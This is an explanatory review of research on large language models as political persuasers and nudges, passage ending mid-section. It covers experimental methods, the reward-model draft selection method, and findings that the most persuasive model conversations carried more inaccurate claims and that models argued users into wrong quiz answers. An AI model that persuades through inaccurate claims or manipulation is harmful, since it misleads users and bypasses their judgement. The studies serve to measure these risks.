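# Large language models as persuaders and social actors, and their use as behavioural nudges

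## What persuasion and nudging are, and how their effects are measured

A large language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and writes replies to the text people give it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Because they can hold a conversation, they can also argue for a policy, ask for a donation, haggle over a price or help two people settle a disagreement. Social scientists have long studied these activities between humans, and they now run similar experiments with a model in place of one of the humans. A second line of research, from behavioural economics, concerns nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented, such as a reminder or a pre-ticked box, that influence what people do without forcing them. Models can write nudges and tailor them to each recipient.

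### How a model comes to argue for something

A model generates its reply one fragment at a time, each a word or part of a word. It calculates how probable every possible next fragment is given the text so far, adds a likely one, and repeats this until the reply is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers that developers set in stages. In pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the model processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm corrects the weights after each mistake. In post-training, developers make the model useful by training it further on selected examples or by applying reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises those they do not.

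A prompt is the text a model receives before it replies. The user writes part of it, and whoever runs the service usually writes another part, the system prompt, which the user may never see. A few words in the system prompt are enough to make a model act as a persuader. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) told some of their models only to be as persuasive as they could, without giving them a strategy.

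Further training can target persuasion more directly. Hackenburg and colleagues trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. They also built a reward model, a second model that predicts how far a reply will move the person's opinion but does not assess its accuracy. At each turn, the main model drafted at least a dozen replies, and the participant saw only the one predicted to change their opinion most.

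An agent is a model that someone has set up to pursue a goal over many steps without approval at each one, as in a negotiation. Other software gives it memory and tools, such as a web browser. A program that buys and sells on its owner's behalf needs this setup, but a chatbot that argues with one person for ten minutes does not.

### Persuasion, nudges and manipulation

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication that the person remains free to reject. For example, a colleague might tell a 25-year-old worker with no pension that her employer will match whatever she pays in, and that money saved now has forty years to grow. She can agree that the argument is correct and still decide that she needs the money for rent.

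Instead of arguing, her employer could enrol all new staff in the pension automatically and let them opt out with a short form. This is a nudge, and it works largely because people tend to keep the default. If a salesman falsely tells her that the law obliges her to buy his company's plan, he is manipulating her, which means influencing her by deceiving her or bypassing her judgement.

The term "nudge" in this sense comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who published *Nudge* in 2008. In *Misconceptions about nudges*, Sunstein (2018) repeats their definition of a nudge as any aspect of the "choice architecture" that alters behaviour predictably "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". Choice architecture is the way options are presented, including their number, order and wording, and what happens if the person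 choosing does nothing.

A reminder that a pension form is due on Friday fits the definition, because it draws the worker's attention to the form without changing her options or their prices. A tax on people without pensions does not fit, because it makes one option more expensive. Subsidies and fines also fail because they change prices, and a ban fails because it removes an option. The word "significantly" leaves some room for argument about very small charges. A nudge must also be easy to avoid. If workers had to send three letters and visit head office to leave an automatic pension, the scheme would not qualify, even though they would still be allowed to leave.

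Some nudges work through inertia, while others inform people or make a choice easier to carry out. A warning label, for example, is a nudge that may also give the reader a reason, so nudging and persuasion partly overlap. Scholars disagree about whether a whole conversation with a model can be a nudge.

Manipulation is harder to define, partly because researchers disagree about whether persuasion includes it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, treats the two as mutually exclusive because persuasion gives people reasons that they can inspect and reject, while manipulation deceives them. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use persuasion as an umbrella term for both rational argument and manipulation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language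 Models for Harmful Manipulation*, follow that usage and treat deception as a special case of manipulation. They treat coercion, which restricts a person's options by force, and nudging as separate categories. These differences matter when reading the evidence, because an experiment on "persuasion" normally counts every change of mind, whether a sound argument or a false claim produced it.

According to Sunstein, many philosophers hold that manipulation subverts a person's capacity for rational deliberation. A related test is whether an influence "bypasses" reason. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that this test is both too narrow and too broad. It misses peer pressure and charm, which can manipulate people who are still reasoning. It also includes ordinary testimony. A patient who accepts a trusted doctor's word without checking it, for example, has skipped the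 deliberation but has not been manipulated. The salesman's lie is easy to classify on any of these accounts, but much of what a persuasive model might do is harder to classify.

### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence on persuasion by models comes from online survey experiments with paid participants. The design used by Hackenburg and colleagues is typical. Participants first rate their agreement with three statements about one political issue, on scales from 0 to 100, and explain their rating in writing. The computer then randomly assigns them to a treatment group or a control group. Treated participants discuss the issue with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position, sending two to ten messages. Afterwards, everyone rates the same statements again. The researchers then debrief participants, which matters because the model may have been instructed to hide its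 purpose.

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, politics, mood and every other trait, including those nobody measured. If their answers differ afterwards by more than chance would produce, the conversation caused the difference.

The control group is necessary because people's answers change even without persuasion. People think about an issue after being surveyed on it, and those who gave an extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time. Chatting with a friendly program might also make participants more agreeable. Many researchers therefore have the control group talk to a model too, but about an unrelated topic, so that both groups have a conversation and only one receives the persuasive content. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), the control group chatted about travel. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence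 can persuade people to take political actions*, used neutral subjects such as recycling and artificial sweeteners.

Some controls are not neutral, so a reader comparing two effects should check which control each was measured against. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control participants information cards that already favoured one side. Comparing a conversation with those cards measures what the conversation adds to reading one-sided material, which is a harder test than comparing it with small talk about travel.

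Random assignment would justify the comparison even if researchers measured attitudes only once, at the end. They also measure them beforehand because people's attitudes differ far more from one another than a short conversation is likely to change them, and accounting for each person's initial attitude removes much of that variation. One worry is that people who have just given an answer will stick to it to be consistent. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared the two designs in six studies and found that measuring attitudes twice gave largely the same estimates with much greater precision.

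### Turning answers into an effect

Suppose researchers test a model that argues for the statement "Every employer should have to enrol its workers in a pension". The average ratings in this invented example look like this:

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation about pensions | 50 | 61 | +11 |
| Conversation about travel | 50 | 52 | +2 |

The model's effect is 61 − 52 = 9 percentage points (pp), where one percentage point is one step on the 0–100 scale. The treatment group moved by 11 points, but the control group moved by 2 without hearing any argument about pensions. Both groups started at the same level here. When starting levels differ slightly, analysts adjust for the difference.

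Other researchers use scales with five or seven steps, where a shift of one step is not equivalent to one point on a 100-point scale. To compare effects across scales, researchers divide them by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. If the SD of the ratings before the conversation was 30 points, the effect in the example is 9 ÷ 30 = 0.30 SD. In their work on political action, Hackenburg and colleagues divide each person's change by the SD of the starting answers and then compare the groups. With the numbers above, that gives 11 ÷ 30 minus 2 ÷ 30, which is again 0.30.

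On an issue where people already agree fairly closely, the SD might be only 15 points, and the same 9-point shift would be 0.60 SD. An effect in SD therefore measures a shift relative to existing disagreement, and converting it back into points requires knowing the SD in points.

Percentage points also measure effects on yes-or-no outcomes. If 30 of every 100 people in the treatment group sign a petition and 18 of every 100 in the control group do, the effect is 12 pp. A 12-point shift on an attitude scale is different because it doesn't show how many people changed sides. Someone who moves from 20 to 32 still disagrees, while someone who moves from 48 to 52 has changed sides. To convert scale answers into something like votes, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, counted support for a policy as a vote in favour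 and neutral or opposed answers as votes against.

Relative percentages also cause confusion, because they can make a small difference sound large. If one model shifts opinion by 10 pp and another by 12 pp, the second can correctly be described as either 2 pp or 20% more persuasive.

In some experiments, the model argues for a policy with some participants and against it with others, depending on each participant's initial view. Shifts in opposite directions would cancel out in a raw average, so analysts reverse the sign for one group. A positive number then means movement towards the side the model argued for. Estimates usually come with a 95% confidence interval, a range that shows how precise the estimate is. If the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

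### Attitudes, intentions, acts and persistence

Agreement with a statement is an attitude, which participants can report without giving anything up. When participants state an intention, they say that they will act, for example that they will sign, donate or enrol. Both are survey answers, and people often fail to do what they sincerely said they would.

An observed act is something researchers can record without relying on the participant's word. How strictly they count it matters. In the petition experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, saying yes to signing counted only as stating an intention. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their first name, last name and email address, agree to receive updates from the campaign and press the button. Anyone who gave up along the way counted as not having signed. Akbulut and colleagues similarly distinguish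 commitment in principle from commitment of money.

Even these acts take little effort compared with changing a diet or moving one's savings, and people do them minutes after the conversation, while being paid to take part in a study.

Persistence is how much of an effect remains later, whether the effect is on an attitude, an intention or a repeated act. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month and compared the later effect with the immediate one. If the 9 pp effect in the pension example had shrunk to 4.5 pp by then, half of it would have persisted. People who answer a second invitation may differ from those who do not, so the researchers measured both effects only among participants who answered both times.

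### When the message may never arrive

In a survey experiment, researchers pay treated participants to have the persuasive conversation, so it is more or less guaranteed to happen. People using a chatbot in ordinary life may never have one. Velez and colleagues gave people a chatbot for everyday use and told it to argue about one policy only when the conversation offered a natural opening, so a participant might go weeks without encountering the argument.

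The reporting guideline *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* defines intention-to-treat analysis as analysing all randomised participants in the groups they were assigned to, which includes those who never encountered the message. This dilutes the measured effect, but researchers accept it because people who encounter a message may differ from those who do not, and regrouping participants by exposure would undo the balance that random assignment created.

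A further calculation estimates the effect on people who received the message because of their assignment. If assignment moved opinion by 2 percentage points on average and raised the share of people who received the message by 50 percentage points, the estimated effect on this group is 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 percentage points. This assumes that assignment influenced opinion only through the message. The 2-point figure is a better guide to the effect of releasing such a chatbot to a whole population of users, while the 4-point figure better reflects how strongly the message affects those who receive it.

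## What makes a model persuasive: an experiment with 19 models and 707 political issues

In three survey experiments published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues compared ways to make a model more persuasive: using a larger model, training it further, writing it a better prompt, and giving it details about the person it is talking to. The results affect who could build a highly persuasive model. If size matters most, only a few wealthy companies could, whereas a prompt costs almost nothing to write.

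### The three experiments

The researchers recruited adults in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, between December 2024 and May 2025. The first experiment compared 13 models of very different sizes and collected conversations for later training. The second tested two ways of training a model to persuade. The third compared four leading commercial models of the time: two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, its larger GPT-4.5, and Grok-3 from xAI. In all three, the researchers randomly varied which persuasion strategy they prompted the model to use and whether they gave it information about the participant beforehand.

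The first round of conversations used ten political positions taken from opinion polls. For the rest, the researchers assembled 697 more, on subjects from housing to national security, balanced between left-leaning and right-leaning. A result that holds across all 707 is unlikely to depend on the peculiarities of one debate.

Hackenburg and colleagues report in their methods section that 42,357 different people took part, based on Prolific account numbers. The sample is usually described by a larger figure, such as the "nearly 77,000 UK participants" in the press release *University of Oxford's Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs (2025)*. This is slightly misleading, because the exact total of 76,977 counts people again each time they took part. Each experiment assigned people to groups afresh, so returning participants do not bias the comparisons,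 and the sample is still very large for this kind of research.

Participants could stop after two messages and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Across all the persuasive conversations, opinion moved by 9.4 percentage points relative to the control group, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the model's position.

Some participants read a persuasive message of about 200 words instead of having a conversation. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.94 percentage points with GPT-4o and 3.60 percentage points with GPT-4.5. Hackenburg and colleagues express these gains as 41% and 52%, but they also report an effect of 6.1 percentage points for GPT-4o's message, which would make the first gain 48%. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect of a single short conversation with GPT-4o remained.

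The table shows what each change added. The right-hand column gives the effect without the change, because an extra 2 percentage points is a larger relative increase from 7 than from 10.

| Change | Added effect | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in pre-training (predicted) | +1.59 pp | 10.6 pp |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.50 pp | 8.6 pp |
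| Reward model added to open models | +2.32 pp | 7.3 pp |
| Reward model added to commercial models | +0.63 pp | 9.8 pp |
| Prompt asking for facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt | +2.29 pp | 8.3 pp |
| Information about the participant | +0.43 pp | 8.5 pp |

### Size and training

Size here means the amount of computation used in pre-training. The largest model used roughly 60,000 times as much as the smallest, a figure that relies on outside estimates for the commercial models because their makers do not publish the amount. Larger models were more persuasive, but each further gain of 1.59 percentage points required ten times as much computation.

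This relationship is hard to measure in commercial models because each company also trains its models in its own undisclosed way. The researchers therefore gave a set of open models, whose weights anyone can download, the same training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. Among these models, a tenfold increase in computation added 1.83 pp. Among the commercial models it added only 0.32 pp (95% confidence interval −1.18 to 1.85), so size did not reliably predict which of them persuaded best.

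The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.76 pp, compared with 8.62 pp for the August 2024 version. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger. Across all conversations in the third experiment, including those with a reward model, the newer GPT-4o led the older one by 3.50 pp, more than the 3.19 pp that the trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to post-training, since the two versions appear to be the same size. OpenAI has not said what it changed, and the experiment does not show that the company was trying to make the model more persuasive.

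### How a reward model chooses a reply

In the second experiment, the researchers trained models specifically to persuade. Their simpler method, imitating successful conversations, added only 0.26 percentage points, which is compatible with no gain.

The reward model worked better. The researchers built it by training a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far the participant's opinion had moved. It was trained to predict that change from the conversation up to a certain point.

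Suppose a model is arguing for automatic pension enrolment, and the participant writes that she needs the money for rent. The model drafts 12 replies to her message (20 in the third experiment). One might express sympathy, another might explain how much her employer would add, and a third might include a story about a retired neighbour. The reward model might predict that these three would produce final shifts of 4, 7 and 5 points. If 7 is the highest score among all the drafts, the participant sees only the reply about her employer's contribution. When she answers, the model writes a new set of drafts, and the reward model scores them again. This process doesn't change the model that writes the drafts, so the whole gain comes from discarding the weaker drafts.

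Selecting among drafts can help only if they differ in quality. This may explain why the reward model added 2.32 pp to open models but only 0.63 pp to commercial ones, whose drafts tend to resemble one another. The researchers also think that their method understates what selection could achieve, because every draft in a set followed the same persuasion strategy, so the reward model could not choose between, for example, a story and a list of statistics.

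The reward model raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 pp to 9 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues report that this made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They conclude that people with modest computing resources could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. This is plausible, but the result depended on a reward model built from GPT-4o and on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants, which a small group would have to obtain.

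### The information account

The models were prompted to use one of eight approaches. The basic prompt named no strategy, while others drew on research into persuasion between humans. The strategies included storytelling; moral reframing, which means connecting a policy to values the listener already holds; and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views at length before arguing.

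Models were most persuasive when prompted to give plenty of facts and evidence. This prompt moved opinion by 10.60 percentage points, 27% more than the 8.34 points for the basic prompt. Prompts to use moral reframing or deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt. Both techniques might still work well for a human canvasser, since people may not believe that a program listens to them or shares their values.

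To find out why the information prompt worked, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count fact-checkable claims, whether true or false, in about 91,000 conversations. On a test set of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers. Prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.30 pp per additional claim. Under the information prompt, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts.

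This suggests an information account, in which models persuade mainly by supplying many relevant claims. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions, and for 75% among commercial models alone. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned also fit this account, as does earlier research on human campaigns, which found that new information tends to move people in its direction whatever they believed before.

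The evidence that making more claims causes a model to be more persuasive is weaker. The researchers assigned prompts at random, but they did not vary the number of claims while keeping everything else the same. A prompt that asks for evidence may also make a model sound more confident or write more. Other researchers have tested length and speed as separate possible explanations by matching models against human debaters.

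The reward model's effect is another problem for the information account. The reward model led open models to make 1.15 more claims per conversation, which at 0.30 pp per claim would explain only about a third of a point of the 2.32 pp gain. Most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps better claims or better timing. Later experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also found that the information account does not hold for acts such as signing a petition.

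### Persuasive and less accurate

A search-enabled version of GPT-4o then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of the professional fact-checkers, although the fact-checkers had checked only messages written by the older GPT-4o. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% did.

The share of accurate claims was lower in the most persuasive settings. When the newer GPT-4o received the information prompt, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. GPT-4.5's share fell from 70% to 56% in the second experiment and from 82% to 72% in the third. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was nearly 13 percentage points lower. Adding the reward model to open models lowered the share by about 2 points.

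Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if someone combined every advantage. They used a statistical model to predict which conversations would be most persuasive, then measured the actual effect of the 500 that ranked highest. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 pp on average, and by 26.1 pp among people who had initially disagreed. They averaged 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conversations.

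The experiments do not show that false claims persuade better than true ones. When the researchers told a large open model to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points and persuasion, if anything, fell slightly. The increase was so small that this is a weak test on its own, but a second analysis, which compared conditions with the same total number of claims, also found that more inaccurate claims did not go with more persuasion. The errors seem to be a side effect of asking for many claims at once, perhaps because a model runs out of well-established facts and continues with plausible claims.

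If so, particular methods tend to produce the trade-off, and it need not apply to all persuasion. Some of the results don't show it. Among open models with identical training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Imitation training raised accuracy by almost 5 points without reducing persuasion. An operator can also instruct a model to be truthful, as researchers have done in experiments on conspiracy theories.

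### Voters in three countries

Opinions on a policy may be easier to change than a choice between candidates, whom voters often know well and identify with. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested this before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned each participant to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

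In the American experiment, more than 2,000 people talked to a model that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. Compared with people who talked to the pro-Trump model, those who talked to the pro-Harris model were also 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris and 2.2 percentage points less likely to say they would vote for Trump.

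The effects on vote choice were larger in the other two countries. In Canada they were 8.4 pp for Mark Carney and 9.8 pp for Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland 9.5 pp for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 pp for Karol Nawrocki. Research on human campaigns has found that voters are easier to persuade about candidates they know less about, and most American voters in 2024 presumably already knew a lot about Trump.

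Each of these figures is the gap between people whom a model pushed towards a candidate and people whom a model pushed towards the rival, so it combines two effects. A campaign whose opponents had no such model should expect a smaller effect. Nature Asia's press release (2025) adds that participants knew the model would try to persuade them, which leaves the effect in a real campaign uncertain.

Lin and colleagues also tested the information account by forbidding some models to use facts and evidence. In Canada, this removed most of the effect on voting for Poilievre, reducing it by 6.9 pp. It made no significant difference to voting for Carney or for either candidate in Poland. The reduction for Poilievre may also have occurred because a model that must avoid facts argues badly.

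### Campaign advertisements, and a prompt that backfires

None of these experiments shows whether a model persuades better than the methods campaigns already use. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) made that comparison in two experiments with 19,145 participants in total. It tested models a generation newer, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The conversations were about either a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour or whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower university fees that states charge their own residents.

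On immigration, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing for the policy. The video raised the share of people who supported it by 13.5 pp, and the models raised it by 20.3 pp on average. On the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues took the effect of an advertisement from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the samples. The adjusted effect was 5.9 pp, compared with 13.6 pp for the models. The immigration result is more reliable because both effects came from the same experiment. Neither comparison equalised the time people spent, and a typical conversation included more than 600 words from the model. The results show that a conversation persuades people more than an advertisement does once they have agreed to have it, but an advertisement can also reach people who would never agree.

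These effects are not comparable with the 9.4 pp from the British experiments, because they measure how many people ended up supporting the position the model argued for, while the British figure measures movement on a 100-point scale.

Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive in both experiments and Grok 4 was generally the least, with OpenAI's and Google's models in between. In the second experiment, the averages were 18.7 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. The margins of error overlap widely, so the order is more informative than the exact gaps.

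The information prompt produced the more surprising result. In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues used exactly the wording that had worked best in Britain, and on average it did no better than a plain request to persuade. The average concealed large differences between models:

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 pp | 12.7 pp |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 pp | 11.0 pp |
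| Gemini 3 | 15.9 pp | 13.6 pp |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 pp | 20.3 pp |
| Grok 4 (second experiment) | 10.4 pp | 13.7 pp |

The gains for Claude and Grok are small relative to their margins of error. The losses for the two GPT models are larger, and the same pattern appeared in two separate experiments, so chance is a less likely explanation. GPT-5 went from the most persuasive model under the plain prompt to the least persuasive under the information prompt.

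To look for a reason, Chen and colleagues had another model rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten persuasion strategies. The prominence of sources and numbers had almost no relation to how far the participant's view shifted. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the participant sign a petition or phone a representative, were associated with the largest shifts, and GPT-5 used them most under the plain prompt. Rebutting the participant was associated with smaller shifts. These are only correlations, and the causation may run the other way, since a model is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who already agrees and to rebut someone who does not.

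This result conflicts with the British results partly because the studies measured different things. Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims, while this rating measures how prominent named sources and figures were, and a conversation can contain many claims without either. Still, the result rules out the simplest practical version of the information account, that telling any model to use more facts makes it more persuasive.

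### Conversations and single messages

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached a different conclusion about conversation itself. In May 2024 they ran two experiments in the United States, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 used one of four approaches: a general message, a message customised to the participant's survey answers, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn "motivational interview". The interview used a counselling technique in which the model encouraged people to find their own reasons for changing their minds.

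All four approaches moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 pp, with no clear differences between them, although the researchers had predicted that the general message would have the smallest effect and the interview the largest. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of 2 pp, so they should have detected an advantage for conversation as large as the 3 pp or more found in Britain.

The results are easier to reconcile if conversation's advantage is proportional. A 50% increase in an effect of 2.5 pp is only 1.25 pp, which Argyle and colleagues could easily have missed. The British experiments also used newer models and covered hundreds of issues, often less divisive than American immigration policy. Because they had far more participants, their finding that conversation helps deserves more weight, though the size of the advantage probably varies.

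The motivational interview result is harder to explain with the information account. In that condition the model offered no new information or arguments and only responded to what participants raised, yet it was about as persuasive as in the other conditions. People can apparently change their minds to some extent by talking through what they already know.

How people view a model also affects how well it persuades them. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed a misconception they held about economic policy with ChatGPT. A short warning that the model was biased against their side made it less persuasive. Politicians who describe a model as partisan can therefore make its facts less persuasive, whether or not the description is fair.

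### What remains of personalisation

Much of the earlier worry about political persuasion by models was that campaigns would personalise it, using data about each voter to choose the argument most likely to work on that person. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three versions of personalisation. In the simplest, the prompt included the participant's initial rating and written explanation. In the other two, they trained the model or the reward model on data that also covered age, gender, education, party and similar details. Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points on average, and no version added more than 1 percentage point.

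Argyle and colleagues found no gain, but their experiments could not have detected an effect this small. In Poland, Lin and colleagues found that removing personalisation made no significant difference to vote choice. However, the model arguing for Trzaskowski raised his supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points with personalisation and had no apparent effect without it. Nawrocki's supporters showed no such difference, so the result for Trzaskowski's supporters may be due to chance, given the many comparisons made.

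Together, these findings indicate that giving a model information about someone in advance makes it slightly more persuasive on average. Personalisation can help only if different people respond best to different arguments, so the small gain suggests that an argument that persuades one person usually persuades others too. A gain of half a point could still matter to a campaign that reaches millions of voters, but changing the prompt affected persuasion far more.

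The comparison also leaves out tailoring that happens during the conversation. Even a model with no advance information can answer a participant's particular objection, so the "non-personalised" conversations were already personal to some degree. The British experiments measured the extra value of a short survey completed beforehand, and did not test a model that can draw on months of someone's private messages.

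## Models against champion debaters and professional fundraisers

The experiments described so far compared models with one another, with written messages and with advertisements, but not with a person holding the same conversation. Until recently, studies that included human persuaders suggested that models and humans were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven such studies with 17,422 participants. On average, models were more persuasive than humans by 0.02 SD (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09).

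The studies behind this average differed widely, and about three-quarters of the variation between them was beyond what chance would produce. Seven of the twelve results came from single written messages, and five came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old when the meta-analysis appeared in December 2025. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed format, topic and model together, they found that models did better in conversations than in single messages. But twelve results are too few for an analysis with this many factors, and it also ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4.

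### A quiz with money at stake

One of the seven studies, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), recruited 1,242 people online. Most of them took a quiz of ten two-option questions. Some quiz takers worked alone, while others chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting.

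Quiz takers chose the promoted answer 67.5% of the time when Claude argued for it and 59.9% when a human did. Claude's lead was larger for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%) than for right ones (88.6% against 85.1%). This may be partly because people working alone already got 70% of the questions right, which left less room to help them than to mislead them. Compared with people working alone, quiz takers' accuracy was 15.1 percentage points lower when Claude argued for wrong answers and 7.8 points lower when humans did.

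Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first quiz question and shrank by about one point with each further question, mainly because people became less willing to accept wrong answers. After quiz takers had confidently rejected one of Claude's false answers, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference.

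Liu and colleagues later repeated the quiz with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and compared it with the human persuaders from the first experiment. DeepSeek significantly outperformed them only when it argued for wrong answers, so whether a model beats paid humans depends on the model. The humans were also not especially strong opponents, since they were ordinary online participants who were not allowed to search the web.

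### The human experts

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested models against stronger human opponents. The team, based mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. These included 18,978 conversations in which a model or a human tried to persuade a listener, with 6,923 listeners in total.

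The first three experiments used ten positions on British policy, such as keeping the monarchy, raising the state pension age and banning social media for under-16s. They followed the standard procedure, except that a website matched each listener live with a human persuader or a model. Each pair exchanged typed messages for a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell listeners which they were talking to. The control group had a non-political chat with GPT-4o.

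The models included Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. All received the information prompt from the earlier British experiments. That prompt made some models less persuasive in the tests by Chen and colleagues, so a different one might have increased the models' lead.

The 132 lay persuaders came from the same recruitment website as the listeners and did not prepare. To find talented amateurs, the researchers held a four-round persuasion tournament over three weeks with 1,154 competitors. They invited roughly the top tenth to the main experiment, and 87 took part.

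The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions and 11 continental champions. They had three weeks' notice and spent an average of eight paid hours on research. They also voted for the ten positions they expected to argue most persuasively, and every other group had to argue the same ones.

The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm. They had held a median of about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers, and they received the issues a week in advance.

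The best four people in each group, except the lay persuaders, won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation. Someone exactly as persuasive as the model would have earned a £15 bonus, but the tournament winners averaged about £8 and the debaters about £8.50.

| Persuaders | Hourly pay | Shift relative to control group | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
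| Lay people | £12 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners | £24 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |

The models moved opinion by 12.9 percentage points, and even the debaters achieved only about two-thirds of that. Selection and preparation helped, since the tournament winners and the debaters were both much more persuasive than the lay persuaders. Despite their experience, the canvassers were no more persuasive than the tournament winners, perhaps because typing to a stranger about a policy is very different from their usual work.

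A few people could be much more persuasive than the average, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately. In the first two experiments, the highest estimate was 9.9 pp, 4.0 pp below the models' average. Their method pulls individual estimates towards the group average, which makes outliers less likely. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the models, but chance alone would produce about 16 if everyone were as persuasive as the models. Most people held only about 10 to 25 conversations, too few to measure any individual precisely, but there is no sign of a group who can match the models.

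The models led on all ten issues, by between 3.0 and 9.6 pp. Their lead was larger among listeners who initially disagreed and somewhat larger among those who knew less about the issue. In the first two experiments, slightly more listeners dropped out of conversations with humans than with models, but the lead remained after the researchers allowed for this.

### Two attempts to close the gap

Before the second experiment, the debaters had received no feedback on how persuasive they were. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool built around the model that had beaten them. They could practise against the model, read its instructions and see how much each of their past conversations had persuaded the listener. They could also see what the model would have written at any point in those conversations.

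After coaching, the debaters argued more like the model, writing messages that were 19% longer and making 54% more fact-checkable claims. The model's lead fell from 6.0 pp in the first experiment to 4.1 pp in the second, but the debaters' own effect rose by only 1.0 pp (confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), so it is not clear that coaching made them more persuasive. (The figure in the table is 4.6 pp rather than 6.0 because it uses the models' average over three experiments.)

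In the first experiment, debaters wrote an average of 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words and began replying in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a condition in which the models waited about 92 seconds before each reply and aimed for an average of 51 words.

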